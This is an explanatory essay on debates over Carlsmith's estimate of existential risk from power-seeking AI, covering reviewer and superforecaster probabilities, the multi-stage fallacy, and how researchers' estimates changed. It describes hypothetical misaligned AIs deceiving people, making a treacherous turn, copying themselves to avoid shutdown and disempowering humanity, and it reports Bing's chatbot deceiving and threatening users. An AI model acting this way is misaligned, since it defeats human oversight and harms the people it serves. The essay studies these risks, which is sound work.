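In *Alignment report reviewer questions*, Aschenbrenner (2021) accepted Carlsmith's estimate for alignment difficulty but halved his estimate for disempowerment. He thought powerful agents with bad goals already exist and that competition keeps them in check. His example was China, which he described as having the brainpower of 1.4 billion people and the world's second largest military. He thought a dangerous AI would similarly face rival AIs, including specialised systems for defending computers against hackers, and that governments could stop shipments of chips or bomb data centres. He also thought society was too cautious about new technology, since in 2020 no country had tried to speed up vaccines by deliberately infecting volunteers.

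Carlsmith answered that chimpanzees have lost power to people as a whole, even though people compete with one another and no single person rules the world. He imagined several AIs, each trying to get as many clicks as possible for a different website. They might hold one another in check and still leave people with no power. So competition between AIs protects people only if people can keep up. Carlsmith thought that without aligned APS systems, people could keep up only for a while, if at all. He expected much of the disagreement to be about how much people's other advantages would help them.

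Aschenbrenner agreed that people would be in trouble if one AI suddenly became far more capable than the rest, or if many AIs worked together to deceive humans for years. He thought the second case was unlikely because some of the AIs would probably reveal the deception. Carlsmith didn't think the AIs had to cooperate. He argued that if nobody knew how to align APS systems, all of them would be misaligned for the same reason, and each could take power in its own way.

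Levinstein wanted Carlsmith to say more about the balance of power between aligned and misaligned AIs, and about advantages people have that don't depend on intelligence. But he also thought people might give AIs power voluntarily, and his overall estimate of 12% was more than twice Carlsmith's 5%. Shah, who is not in the table, wrote in the Alignment Newsletter that he differed from Carlsmith mainly because he was more optimistic about possible remedies.

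Reviewers' doubts about whether people would fail to stop a dangerous AI are split between two premises, high-impact failures and disempowerment. Garfinkel found the two hard to judge separately, because a trillion dollars of damage could mean anything from a financial crash to a pandemic. The software engineer thought that warning shots would prevent most high-impact failures, and gave 10% for high-impact failures and 90% for disempowerment. Aschenbrenner gave 65% and 20%. Multiplying each pair gives similar results, 9% and 13%, even though the individual estimates differ widely.

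The median of these products across all ten reviewers is 30%, well below the median for alignment difficulty. When the argument is divided this way, the weakest step is from misaligned systems to the loss of human power. But combining any two premises produces a lower number, so the ranking depends partly on how Carlsmith divided the argument into premises.

The reviewers also understood disempowerment differently. Aschenbrenner expected people to stop any AI with terrible goals, so he thought an AI that did take over would probably be only slightly misaligned, such as one that maximised economic output and neglected opera. He mostly left such mild cases out of his 20% for disempowerment, and said including them would have lowered his 50% for catastrophe. Garfinkel's 75% for catastrophe partly reflected the possibility of an AI that ruled well but refused to give up power, though he wasn't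 sure whether this counted as disempowerment. Carlsmith thought people would usually lose power because they couldn't prevent it, which gives no reason to expect the AI's goals to be mild.

### A second group of forecasters

In October 2023, Carlsmith added results from 21 superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting contests. Good Judgment, a forecasting company, had recruited them. They first answered alone, then read and challenged one another's views, and gave their final answers in May 2023. Their median estimates were higher than the reviewers' for the first two premises, at 80% for timelines and 90% for incentives, and almost the same for alignment difficulty, at 58%.

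The superforecasters were much more optimistic about what would happen next. Their median estimates were 25% for high-impact failures, 5% for disempowerment and 40% for catastrophe, and they put the whole argument at 1%. Disempowerment had the lowest median in both groups, narrowly among the reviewers and by a wide margin among the superforecasters. Alignment difficulty was not one of the superforecasters' main doubts.

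The forecasts are useful support for ranking disempowerment as the weakest premise, but weaker support than 21 independent opinions would be, because the forecasters had discussed their answers. Good forecasting records also rarely include questions about events decades away. The forecasters' 40% for catastrophe is harder to interpret, because Carlsmith considered that premise largely an ethical question about how bad it would be for people to lose power.

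### Do the numbers match the essays?

The reviewers' doubts about alignment difficulty match Garfinkel's and Grace's arguments that training might produce acceptable goals, and their doubts about disempowerment match Grace's argument that intelligence alone doesn't bring control. But Shah, Drexler and Grace had also devoted much of their effort to whether advanced AI would be a goal-directed agent, and Ngo was least confident about that part of his own argument. The premise closest to this in the table is incentives, with a median of 80%, and only Thorstad put it below 50%.

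This probably doesn't mean the reviewers rejected those essays. Carlsmith had tried to avoid relying on utility maximisation, and his premise is only that people will have strong incentives to build systems that plan. A reviewer could agree and still doubt that the systems would pursue their goals single-mindedly. Garfinkel, for example, gave the premise 80% but used the couch potato to argue that a planner need not be single-minded.

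The table has no column for the sudden jump, which Garfinkel and Adamczewski had examined closely, because Carlsmith's argument doesn't require it. Expectations about the jump still affected reviewers' answers. Aschenbrenner was optimistic partly because he expected many AIs of similar strength, and Soares was pessimistic partly because he expected AI to pass quickly through the stage at which a failure would be serious but survivable. Neither had a place to give a probability for the jump itself, so the table can't show whether it was weaker than the premises Carlsmith kept.

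## Is it a mistake to judge the case one premise at a time?

Kokotajlo's probabilities for Carlsmith's six premises multiply to about 44%, but he put the overall risk at 65%. He and Soares suspected that Carlsmith's method produces totals that are too low. The alleged error is called the multi-stage fallacy, and Yudkowsky illustrated it with a forecast about Donald Trump.

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages between Trump and the Republican presidential nomination. He gave Trump at best a 50% chance at each stage, or about 2% overall. By the following March Trump had passed four of the six, and prediction markets, where people bet on future events, put his chance of the nomination at 74%, whereas Silver's reasoning implied 25% for the two remaining stages. Yudkowsky accepted that a low early estimate could be reasonable, but objected that people can make almost anything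 look improbable by dividing it into enough stages. The Alignment Forum's entry *Multiple stage fallacy* quotes him calling the practice "a doomed methodology".

His criticism is that people avoid extreme probabilities, don't properly take the earlier steps into account, and overlook other routes to the same outcome. A forecaster can make any one of these mistakes without the other two.

### Avoiding extreme probabilities

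The market price implied roughly a 90% chance that Trump would win enough delegates, and an 80% chance that he would then get through the convention. Yudkowsky thought forecasters would hesitate to give such high numbers, especially if they had read about the dangers of overconfidence. This caution compounds over several steps. If each of six steps really has a 95% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all six is 74%, but a forecaster who cautiously gives each step 80% gets 26%.

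In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Soares argued that people who try to look reasonably uncertain about n steps end up with a total probability of around 1 in 2ⁿ, which is about 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's 5% estimate falls between these figures, and Soares worried that it was mostly a product of the method.

But many numbers fall between 1.6% and 12.5%, and Carlsmith didn't answer 50% every time. His answers ranged from 40% to 95%, and his total was more than three times what six answers of 50% would give. Soares also answered both versions himself. He got 77% with three premises and 69% with six, and thought the true figure was higher than either. The extra premises therefore lowered his estimate by eight percentage points, far too little to explain the difference between 5% and 77%.

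Most of that difference comes from what the two men believed about AI. Carlsmith had put a three-premise version of the argument in an appendix. He gave a 65% probability that people can build the systems, 35% that safe ones are much harder to build than attractive but unsafe ones, and 20% that the unsafe ones then cause an existential catastrophe. Soares gave the same premises 85%, 95% and 95%.

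Carlsmith's three numbers also multiply to about 5%. This is only weak evidence that the number of premises didn't matter, because he tried to keep his versions consistent.

### Steps with a common cause

Multiplying works only if each probability assumes that all the earlier steps have happened. Suppose a catastrophe requires developers to release a dangerous AI and governments to fail to stop it. There is a 20% chance that society is careless about AI, in which case each of these failures has a 90% chance. If society is careful, each has a 10% chance. Overall, each failure then has a 26% chance:

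0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26

Someone who multiplies 26% by 26% gets about 7%. But the true chance of both is

0.2 × 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.17

The release of a dangerous AI is evidence that society is careless, so it raises the chance that governments will fail from 26% to about 65%.

Carlsmith asked for conditional probabilities, but Yudkowsky thought that even people who know to use them adjust too little, because imagining a surprise changes their minds less than seeing one. His worst example was Jeff Kaufman's estimate of whether cryonics, which freezes people at death in the hope of reviving them later, would work. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), Kaufman replied that all his probabilities already assumed that nothing had gone wrong earlier. A reader was not convinced that he had adjusted enough. Kaufman's numbers gave only about a 3% chance that a person would be frozen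 and kept frozen successfully. If that happened, it might be because cryonics had become a large and successful industry, which would also make revival more likely.

The same dispute arose over *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares. The philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog reviewed it and gave a 90% chance that people build superhuman AI, 30% that ordinary training fails to align it, 30% that better methods fail too, 40% that people don't shut it down after a near miss, and 80% that it can then defeat humanity. These multiply to 2.6%. The blogger knew about the multi-stage fallacy and wrote that each number assumed the earlier failures. *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* replied that saying this does not remove the danger of committing the fallacy.

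The two 30% figures show why. If ordinary training had failed, alignment would probably be harder than the blogger expected, so better methods would be more likely to fail too. If the second figure were 60% instead of 30%, the total would double to 5.2%. But the blogger may have already allowed for this, and readers can't tell from the number alone.

Kokotajlo thought that much of the optimism about Carlsmith's premises depended on warning shots, which people might not get. Their absence would be a common cause of several failures. Carlsmith accepted that a rapid takeoff or general incompetence might be another. He also suggested that Yudkowsky might be right about AI in general, which could link the premises. But he thought the difficulty of alignment had little to do with how soon people can build advanced AI or how well society responds. He proposed making any important common cause a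 premise of its own. For example, a forecaster in 2015 could have asked how likely Trump was to be an unusually effective campaigner, then estimated his chances if he was and if he wasn't.

### Routes that are not on the list

A conclusion can be true even if some of its premises are false. For example, someone might release a dangerous AI by accident, or build one out of scientific curiosity without a strong incentive. Carlsmith accepted this and called his estimate a lower bound. Lifland's six answers multiplied to 30%, but he put the risk of any existential catastrophe involving AI at 35–40%.

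In the comments on his *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, Carlsmith said he didn't think the missing routes made up more than about half of the risk from power-seeking AI. He argued that almost every story of this kind involves people being able to build the systems, great damage, and the loss of human power. If he was right, adding the missing routes would at most about double his 5% estimate, which would still leave it below Soares's.

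Critics sometimes count routes to catastrophe that belong to a different question. *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* points out that people might use an obedient AI to build a biological weapon. This possibility is a good reason to worry about AI, but it doesn't show that an estimate of the risk from misaligned AI is too low. Bentham's Bulldog had estimated the risk from misuse separately, at about 8%.

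### Does survival also need many things to go right?

In his appendix, Carlsmith restated the argument in terms of survival, because people may think it more respectable to doubt whatever claim they are given. In this version, people avoid catastrophe if nobody can build the systems, if safe ones are not much harder to build, or if unsafe ones don't cause a catastrophe. He still put the chance of survival at about 95%.

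Soares said that this didn't address his complaint, because catastrophe still required every premise to be true. Suppose someone considers three ways to survive, any one of which is enough, and gives each a 50% chance, assuming the earlier ones have failed. The chance of survival is then 87.5%. With six ways it is over 98%, so middling estimates now make survival look almost certain.

Soares suggested an argument that instead lists the requirements for survival. To survive to 2070, humanity might need at least twenty years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem, and researchers who take alignment seriously and handle it competently. Someone trying to be suitably uncertain might assign these 50%, 75% and 60%, for a 22.5% chance of survival. Soares said these weren't his own numbers. He wanted people to reconcile such an estimate with the one they got by listing the requirements for catastrophe.

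Carlsmith found the exercise helpful but doubted that all three conditions were necessary. People might survive with less than twenty years to prepare, and a research community that wasn't very competent might still solve a fairly easy problem. This makes a large difference. If humanity is certain to survive when all three conditions hold, and has a 50% chance otherwise, its overall chance is about 61%:

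0.225 + 0.775 × 0.5 ≈ 0.61

Lifland compared the problem to a strategy board game, in which good players look for positions that make a win likely. He thought Carlsmith's premises encouraged readers to picture a particular AI system or group of systems disempowering humanity. The harder question was how to reach a state in which no developer would release such a system. If twenty developers each have an independent 95% chance of avoiding disaster, the chance that all twenty avoid it is about 36%. Very high probabilities of failure might therefore be reasonable, even though they sound overconfident.

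This is a good objection to anyone who considers only the most careful developer, but the developers' chances are not independent. If one of them finds a cheap and reliable way to align AI, the others can use it, so the chance that all of them avoid disaster could be much higher than 36%. Carlsmith agreed that people need to reach a state in which nobody releases such systems, but he thought a forecast of whether the future will be good would have to cover too much else, including misuse of AI and risks unrelated to it. Lifland replied that even a forecast limited to obvious catastrophes has to consider which states would be stable.

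Dividing survival into steps can exaggerate danger just as easily. *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* describes a hypothetical forecaster who knows little about any particular year and gives humanity a 99% chance of surviving advanced AI in each one. Multiplied over a hundred years, these apparently cautious estimates imply a 63% chance that AI kills everyone.

*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* points out that listing many routes to catastrophe has a similar effect. Suppose a writer describes ten mutually exclusive routes and gives each a 5% probability, for a total of 50%. If the true probability of each route is 1%, the total should be 10%, but no single estimate looks unreasonable.

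### Do the critics make the same mistake?

Thorstad's total of 0.00002% comes mainly from two very low estimates, 0.1% for alignment difficulty and 0.5% for disempowerment, rather than from many middling ones. If both were 50%, his total would be about 1%. The more serious question is whether he adjusted enough for the earlier premises. When he estimates disempowerment, he has to assume that alignment proved difficult, which he had given a one-in-a-thousand chance, and that AI has done a trillion dollars of damage. Someone that badly surprised should doubt their other beliefs about AI, and it is hard to see how they could still be 99.5% confident that people would keep control.

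In an extra question about the fallacy, Good Judgment asked its superforecasters whether multiplying their answers gave a different result from estimating the total directly, and in which direction. As a group they put the chance that all six premises are true at 1%, while their median answers for the premises multiply to only about 0.2%. This fits the complaint that the method lowers totals. But the median forecaster on one premise may not be the median on the next, so the two figures could differ even if nobody made a mistake.

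The superforecasters also answered questions that didn't divide the argument into six premises. They gave a 40% chance of AGI by 2070 and, if that happened, a 6% chance that out-of-control AGI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2200. Together these imply about a 2.4% chance of both, over a much longer period. So Carlsmith's format can't be the main reason for their optimism.

Grace didn't multiply probabilities for her gaps, and doing so would give a poor estimate of the risk, partly because one discovery could fill several gaps. For example, if ordinary training turned out to produce single-minded agents with long-term goals, this would answer several of her objections. Multiplying treats the gaps as independent, so if there were ten and each had an 80% chance of being filled, the chance that all of them are filled would come out at about 11%.

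A gap in an argument is not evidence that its conclusion is false. If someone predicts rain because they misread a barometer, it may still rain. Grace's list should reduce the confidence of people who expected catastrophe because of the basic case, but it doesn't show how likely catastrophe is. Some of her points are also reasons to expect a safer outcome, such as her argument that customers would prefer AI with limited agency.

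A reader of Carlsmith's draft report objected that a 5% risk means being about 95% confident that no such catastrophe will happen by 2070, which seemed far too confident. It seemed to this reader that catastrophe would happen unless something surprising prevented it. But 95% confidence that something won't happen is often reasonable when it would require several unlikely things. The reader acknowledged this, giving the example of an urn with balls of seventeen colours, where we should be about 94% confident that a ball we draw won't be magenta. The disagreement was about whether catastrophe is the default or one outcome among many, and changing the number of premises won't settle that.

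### When does it help to take the steps separately?

Carlsmith's main defence was that some predictions really require several things to happen. If someone predicts that you will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you, the right response is to consider each event separately. People who judge a whole chain of events at once tend to overestimate its probability, because they stay too close to the probability of a single step. A forecaster who commented on Carlsmith's draft said better forecasters often divide questions this way, and that doing so usually corrects their estimates downwards. But the longest chain this forecaster remembered using had four steps.

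Another reader admired how Bostrom examined a single argument from every side, and thought that a chain of six probabilities made mistakes harder to find. Carlsmith answered that *Superintelligence* also contains a chain of claims, about a fast takeoff, a decisive strategic advantage, the difficulty of alignment and the pursuit of power. But Bostrom didn't assign a probability to each claim, so readers can't tell how likely he thought catastrophe was.

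Judging premises separately is most useful for finding out where people disagree, and when different evidence bears on each step. For the total, it is safer to make a direct estimate as well and investigate any difference. Kokotajlo's answers for the six premises multiply to about 44%, but his direct estimate was 65%. If Carlsmith was right about which premises nearly every catastrophe requires, routes that the premises leave out could add to the total only in cases where incentives are weak or alignment is not especially difficult. Kokotajlo's answers give those cases a probability of 25%, so more than four-fifths of them would have to end in catastrophe to explain the difference. It is more likely that he thought his answers for the premises were too low, or that he raised his total out of respect for more pessimistic researchers. Small changes to the answers would be enough, since six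 answers of 87% give roughly 44% and six answers of 93% give 65%.

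## Did the critiques change researchers' own probabilities?

The best evidence of whether the critiques changed anyone's mind comes from people who gave a number both before and after examining the arguments. Comparing an optimist with a pessimist is much less informative, since they may have disagreed from the start. Carlsmith first put the probability of AI catastrophe at 5%, but about a year later, in May 2022, he added a note to his report that his estimate had risen above 10%. Garfinkel's estimate had fallen by 2020 to roughly a tenth of what it once was.

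### Why Carlsmith's estimate rose

In an essay of May 2023, Carlsmith explained that he had realised soon after releasing the report that 5% was too low. He had given a 65% chance that people would be able to build APS systems by 2070. If they did, his numbers implied a risk of only about 8%:

0.05 / 0.65 ≈ 0.08

He was therefore committed to being about 92% confident that people would be fine once such systems existed. But when he imagined facing billions of machines that were better than people at science, strategy and persuasion, he expected to be much more frightened than that confidence would suggest.

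This reason has little to do with the critiques. Carlsmith had noticed that his estimate didn't match how he expected to feel later, and he attributed the mismatch to his gut feelings. He hadn't found a new premise or a better answer to an objection. When he first heard about AI risk, in 2013, he laughed. He later took the arguments seriously, but they never felt real. At the Future of Humanity Institute, he once asked someone how to picture an AI killing people and was told "whirling knives". For years he thought his lack of fear might be a reason to doubt the arguments. Then language models improved about as quickly as he had expected, and they alarmed him anyway. He decided that his gut feelings hadn't reflected things he already knew.

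He used a simple calculation to show how this can go wrong. Suppose there is an 80% chance that a future model will be frighteningly capable. If it is, you will put the risk of catastrophe at 50%, and if it isn't, at 10%. Your estimate today should then be 42%:

0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.42

If you say 10% today, you are waiting to see something you already expect.

An estimate can still be more likely to rise than to fall. Carlsmith credits Grace with the example of a boat on a river. You think there is an 80% chance of a waterfall ahead and a 10% chance that any waterfall is big enough to kill you, so your chance of dying is 8%. If there is no waterfall, a sign will tell you so. If you reach the place where the sign would be and don't see one, your chance of dying rises to 10%, though you will still probably survive.

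Carlsmith's 5% could also have risen as advanced AI came closer, but only to about 8%, even if he became certain that people would be able to build it. To reach an estimate above 10%, he must also have come to think that such systems, once people could build them, would be more dangerous than he had first thought.

But fear can be a bad guide to risk. Someone who is afraid of flying shouldn't think a crash more likely just because they know they will panic on the plane. Carlsmith accepted this, but he trusted his future self, who would have seen much more of the evidence. That is reasonable, though it makes his new figure partly a judgement about his own reliability. The mismatch between his estimate and the fear he expected to feel showed that one of them was wrong, so he could instead have kept the 5% and decided that he would be too frightened.

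The same reasoning limits how confident sceptics can be. Nobody should think there is more than a one in ten chance that their estimate will rise tenfold, or more than a one in a thousand chance that it will rise a thousandfold. Thorstad's estimate was 0.00002%, so he should have thought there was at most a one in 10,000 chance that evidence would ever raise it above 0.2%. According to Carlsmith, Thorstad came to think that even this number was too high, and doubted that it made sense to estimate the risk at all. The limit also applies to people who are 99.99% sure of catastrophe, who should think they are very unlikely to find grounds for hope.

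### Garfinkel's estimate fell and then rose

Garfinkel answered readers' questions online after his 2020 interview with Lempel and colleagues, and put the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe in the next century at between 0.1% and 1%. One reader remembered him saying that his estimate had dropped by an order of magnitude, and inferred that it had once been between 1% and 10%. Garfinkel agreed that these were roughly his numbers. This is the clearest case of a critic's estimate falling substantially as he lost confidence in the classic arguments. He still thought the risk was high enough to justify a lot of work.

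The interview also led at least one listener to lower their estimate of the chance that a takeoff lasting less than six months will happen this century, from 10–30% to 5–20%. Their estimate had been about 50% immediately after reading *Superintelligence*. These figures concern how quickly AI will advance, not the chance that it will cause a catastrophe. The ranges before and after the interview overlap a good deal, so its effect was probably modest.

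Garfinkel thought that many people in the field had become more sceptical of the classic arguments over the previous two or three years, and that Christiano's essay on takeoff speeds had been influential. He remembered that people had once expected advanced AI so soon that they wondered whether anyone starting a doctorate in machine learning would finish in time to help. Shah's experience was similar. Another participant's experience was mostly different, and they pointed out that Holden Karnofsky, who led Open Philanthropy, had started taking AI risk more seriously in 2016.

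Some people agreed with the critiques without becoming less worried. Wei Dai told Garfinkel that he was pessimistic about AI, but that the classic arguments had never fully captured his reasons. Someone with that view can agree that Bostrom's argument has gaps without changing their estimate of the risk.

In *Ben Garfinkel on AI Governance*, a Hear This Idea interview from after the release of GPT-4, Garfinkel put the existential risk from AI this century at a low to mid single-digit percentage. This was several times his 2020 figure, but he didn't explain the increase. He still found the classic arguments weak. He said, for example, that Bostrom and Yudkowsky had imagined an AI improving itself by rewriting its code, whereas modern systems improve mainly through long training with large amounts of data and computing power.

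Garfinkel's concern rested partly on a comparison with human evolution, though he found the comparison more reassuring than most people worried about AI do. Evolution often rewarded killing, yet most people have a strong aversion to it, and would probably refuse to kill a chimpanzee with their bare hands for $10 even if nobody would find out. Developers could penalise violence in AI much more consistently than evolution did in people. But some people lack this aversion, and others care about things evolution never rewarded, such as the welfare of digital minds in distant galaxies. Since nobody understands very well how AI models make decisions, he thought it would be overconfident to feel calm.

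He also said that nobody should hold such an estimate very firmly, because there is no agreed way to choose a starting estimate or decide how much an argument should change it. He himself switched between low and middle single digits. The rise from 2020 may therefore reflect the evidence less than it appears to.

Garfinkel expected further study to make people less worried about AI. He thought this had happened with climate change as a threat to humanity's survival. Researchers noticed that standard climate models paid little attention to extreme feedback loops, became more worried, then looked into those loops and found them quite unlikely. With AI, he thought there might be a 10% chance that the arguments would turn out to be very strong once researchers filled in the gaps.

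This is compatible with Carlsmith's point about expected changes. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a complete argument would justify an estimate of 30%, and a 90% chance that it would justify almost nothing. The right estimate today is about 3%, even though you will probably lower it later. Carlsmith was thinking about how estimates change as AI gets closer, and Garfinkel about how they change as people examine the arguments, so both changes could happen to the same person.

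### Why some researchers were optimistic

In 2019 AI Impacts interviewed four researchers who thought AI safety would probably be solved without special effort: Paul Christiano, Rohin Shah, Robin Hanson, and Adam Gleave, who also worked on AI safety. Shah wrote in his newsletter that all four were relatively unconvinced by the traditional arguments and thought a sudden jump in AI capabilities was unlikely. They also expected the problem to become easier as people learned more about powerful AI, and expected ordinary machine learning researchers to try to fix it.

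Shah gave about a 90% chance that AI would not cause an existential catastrophe even without additional work by longtermists, people who give great weight to the distant future. He thought nobody wanted to build misaligned AI, and that developers would have little reason to race recklessly if this gained them only slightly more power. He put the chance of catastrophe at 70% if there was a sudden jump, though he was very unsure of this number. The two figures are consistent only if he put the chance of a jump at about one in seven or less. His optimism therefore depended heavily on a jump being unlikely, and Garfinkel and Adamczewski had questioned the premise that one would happen. Looking back at the interview, Shah said most of his optimism came from expecting warning signs that researchers wouldn't ignore, and from thinking the arguments for AI risk were "not watertight".

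Christiano estimated that AI risk reduced the expected value of the future by about 10%, and that a concerted effort could halve that loss. He thought the argument for catastrophe could fail in many places. There might be no serious problem, people might solve it with a little effort, or they might agree not to build dangerous systems. Evidence such as an AI attempting a treacherous turn and failing would make him more worried.

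He also argued that few things can each reduce the value of the future by 10%, because otherwise no value would be left. A reader objected that each risk might remove only a share of the value left by the others. Ten independent risks of 10% would still leave about 35% of the value, so his argument is weaker than it sounds.

Gleave thought there was about a 10% chance that alignment was so hard that only AI designed from mathematical principles would be safe, a caricature of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's view. He also doubted that an AI with no resources or legal protection could defeat humanity, and Grace later expressed a similar doubt. But he thought safety work was worthwhile because some organisations were trying very hard to build AGI, and the field wasn't concentrating on making its systems reliable.

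Hanson expected human-level AI to take centuries. He thought perhaps a hundred people should monitor the problem, and that most work on it would be wasted until someone had a concrete design to study. He also worried that the thousands of "fans" of AI safety might predict disaster so confidently that nobody would listen to later warnings.

The interviews are good evidence of why some well-informed people were optimistic, but not of what the field as a whole believed, because AI Impacts had chosen the interviewees for their optimism. Whether an estimate seems optimistic also depends on what it is compared with. Shah's 10% was twice Carlsmith's original estimate, and most people outside the field would find a one in ten chance of existential catastrophe terrifying.

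### What other researchers thought

Two surveys from 2021 covered more of the field. Rob Bensinger, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote to about 117 people who worked on long-term risks from AI, and 44 replied. He asked how likely each of two causes was to make the future drastically less valuable than it could have been. The median answer was 20% for too little technical safety research and 30% for AI systems not doing what the people deploying them intended.

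Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett asked researchers which scenario would be the cause if AI led to an existential catastrophe. Among the 75 who replied, no single scenario stood out. This fits Adamczewski's and Ngo's observation that people in the field were worried for many different reasons. It also means that even a good objection to Bostrom's scenario would not address many of those worries.

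The medians in Bensinger's survey are far above Garfinkel's estimate from the year before. But more than half of the people Bensinger wrote to didn't answer, and the most worried may have been the most willing to reply. A single survey also can't show whether anyone had changed their mind.

Grace concluded in 2022 that existential risk from AI was a reasonable concern, but she didn't see how anyone could think it overwhelmingly likely. Her essay is therefore compatible with Carlsmith's estimate of above 10%, and even with Bensinger's medians, but much harder to reconcile with Soares's figure of more than 77%.

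These estimates are easy to compare wrongly because they measure different things:

| Who and when | Estimate | What it measures | By when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano, 2019 | About 10% | The share of the future's expected value lost because of AI risk | No date |
| Shah, 2019 | About 10% | An existential catastrophe caused by AI, without additional work by longtermists | No date |
| Garfinkel, 2020 | 0.1–1% | An existential catastrophe caused by AI | Within a century |
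| Carlsmith, 2021 | About 5% | An existential catastrophe in which all six of his premises are true | 2070 |
| Carlsmith, 2022 | Above 10% | The same | 2070 |
| Garfinkel, after GPT-4 | Low to mid single digits | Existential risk from AI | The end of the century |
| Christiano, 2023 | 15% | A takeover by AI systems that people build | No date |

Christiano's two figures measure different things, so they don't show that he became more worried. A takeover might leave some of the future's value intact, so a 15% chance of a takeover could reduce the expected value by only 10%. He also thought the chance of a takeover would be about 50% if nobody tried to prevent it, so his 15% depended on what he expected other people to do.

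Only Carlsmith's two estimates use the same definition and the same date. Garfinkel's definitions and dates are similar enough to suggest that his probability really rose, but he said in the later interview that his method was too rough for the exact time horizon to matter.

### What else moved the numbers?

AI progressed rapidly during the years of the critiques, and Carlsmith noticed that each impressive new model made many people more worried. He thought this was reasonable for people who were surprised by the progress, or who learned something new from seeing experts sign letters or leave their jobs, but less reasonable for people who had expected the progress. By 2023 he had also seen several old predictions start to come true. Microsoft's chief executive had announced a "race" with Google, and Microsoft's Bing chatbot had tried to deceive and threaten its users, though Carlsmith didn't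 think this was the most worrying kind of deception.

An estimate can also change because its author decides to trust a calculation more or less. In *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's why*, where P(doom) means the probability of catastrophe from AI, a forum writer describes judging eleven claims separately and getting about 37.5%. The writer thought this was far too high and reduced it to 3.38% to allow for possible biases. About a year later the estimate had risen to 17.42%, partly because the writer had changed some of the eleven probabilities. The original correction had divided the estimate by about eleven, a larger change than the roughly fivefold increase over the following year. The decimal places are misleading because the result depends more on how far the writer trusts the method than on any of the claims.

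The average in a field can also change without anyone changing their mind. Garfinkel told Hear This Idea that it wasn't unusual for people working on the long-term effects of AI to put the chance of a lasting catastrophe at 20%. They might be right, since they have studied the arguments more carefully than anyone else. But people who find the arguments frightening are more likely to change careers because of them, and newcomers tend to move towards their colleagues' opinions. Garfinkel didn't know how much each of these mattered. If the critiques persuaded some people that AI risk was small, many of them probably went to work on something else, and surveys of the field would not have included them.

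### Can argument bring people closer together?

The Forecasting Research Institute tested this directly in April and May 2023. It recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, and asked them to work out why they disagreed. The worried participants were specialists recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy and other effective altruists. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, and the other two were specialists. Over eight weeks, both groups read background material, wrote forecasts and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

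| Group | Median chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Worried | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptical | 0.10% | 0.12% |

Each group's median moved by a fifth towards the other's. The worried group's estimate went from 250 times the sceptics' to about 170 times. The discussion may have had less effect than these changes suggest, because many participants said their estimates had changed for reasons other than the arguments they heard during the project.

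Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to have been the main problem. In both groups, the median estimate was about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work. But the median worried participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. Their estimates of the harm AI would do over the next thousand years were much closer. The worried group gave a 40% chance, and the sceptics 30%, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being in that time.

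The researchers found deeper differences in how the groups reasoned. The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The worried group started from what happened to other large animals when people arrived, and gave such arguments more weight. Someone who distrusts long arguments in general won't be very interested in whether one step has been corrected.

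One reader of the results suggested that the worried group had to argue at length, because predicting a break with the past takes more explanation than predicting that things will continue as before. Another reader thought this was probably true, but replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that if one fails to move good forecasters, that is strong evidence against it. This reader added that people who work on AI safety have personal reasons to believe that their work is important. The second reader is right that a long argument isn't reliable just because it is needed, but forecasters who distrust all such arguments might have rejected a good one too, so their reaction is weaker evidence than this reader suggested.

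The study was small, and the institute chose participants because they disagreed strongly. They were probably harder to persuade than someone who has just read *Superintelligence*. They also debated opponents for eight weeks, while Garfinkel spent years examining an argument he had once believed. The results are good evidence that argument rarely brings committed opponents closer to agreement, but weaker evidence that the critiques had no effect on anyone else.

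Participants also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The sceptics said demonstrations like this would persuade them more than theory had. The worried group would feel somewhat safer if years of progress passed without such a demonstration. But the researchers expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between the groups. Another highly informative question for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds.
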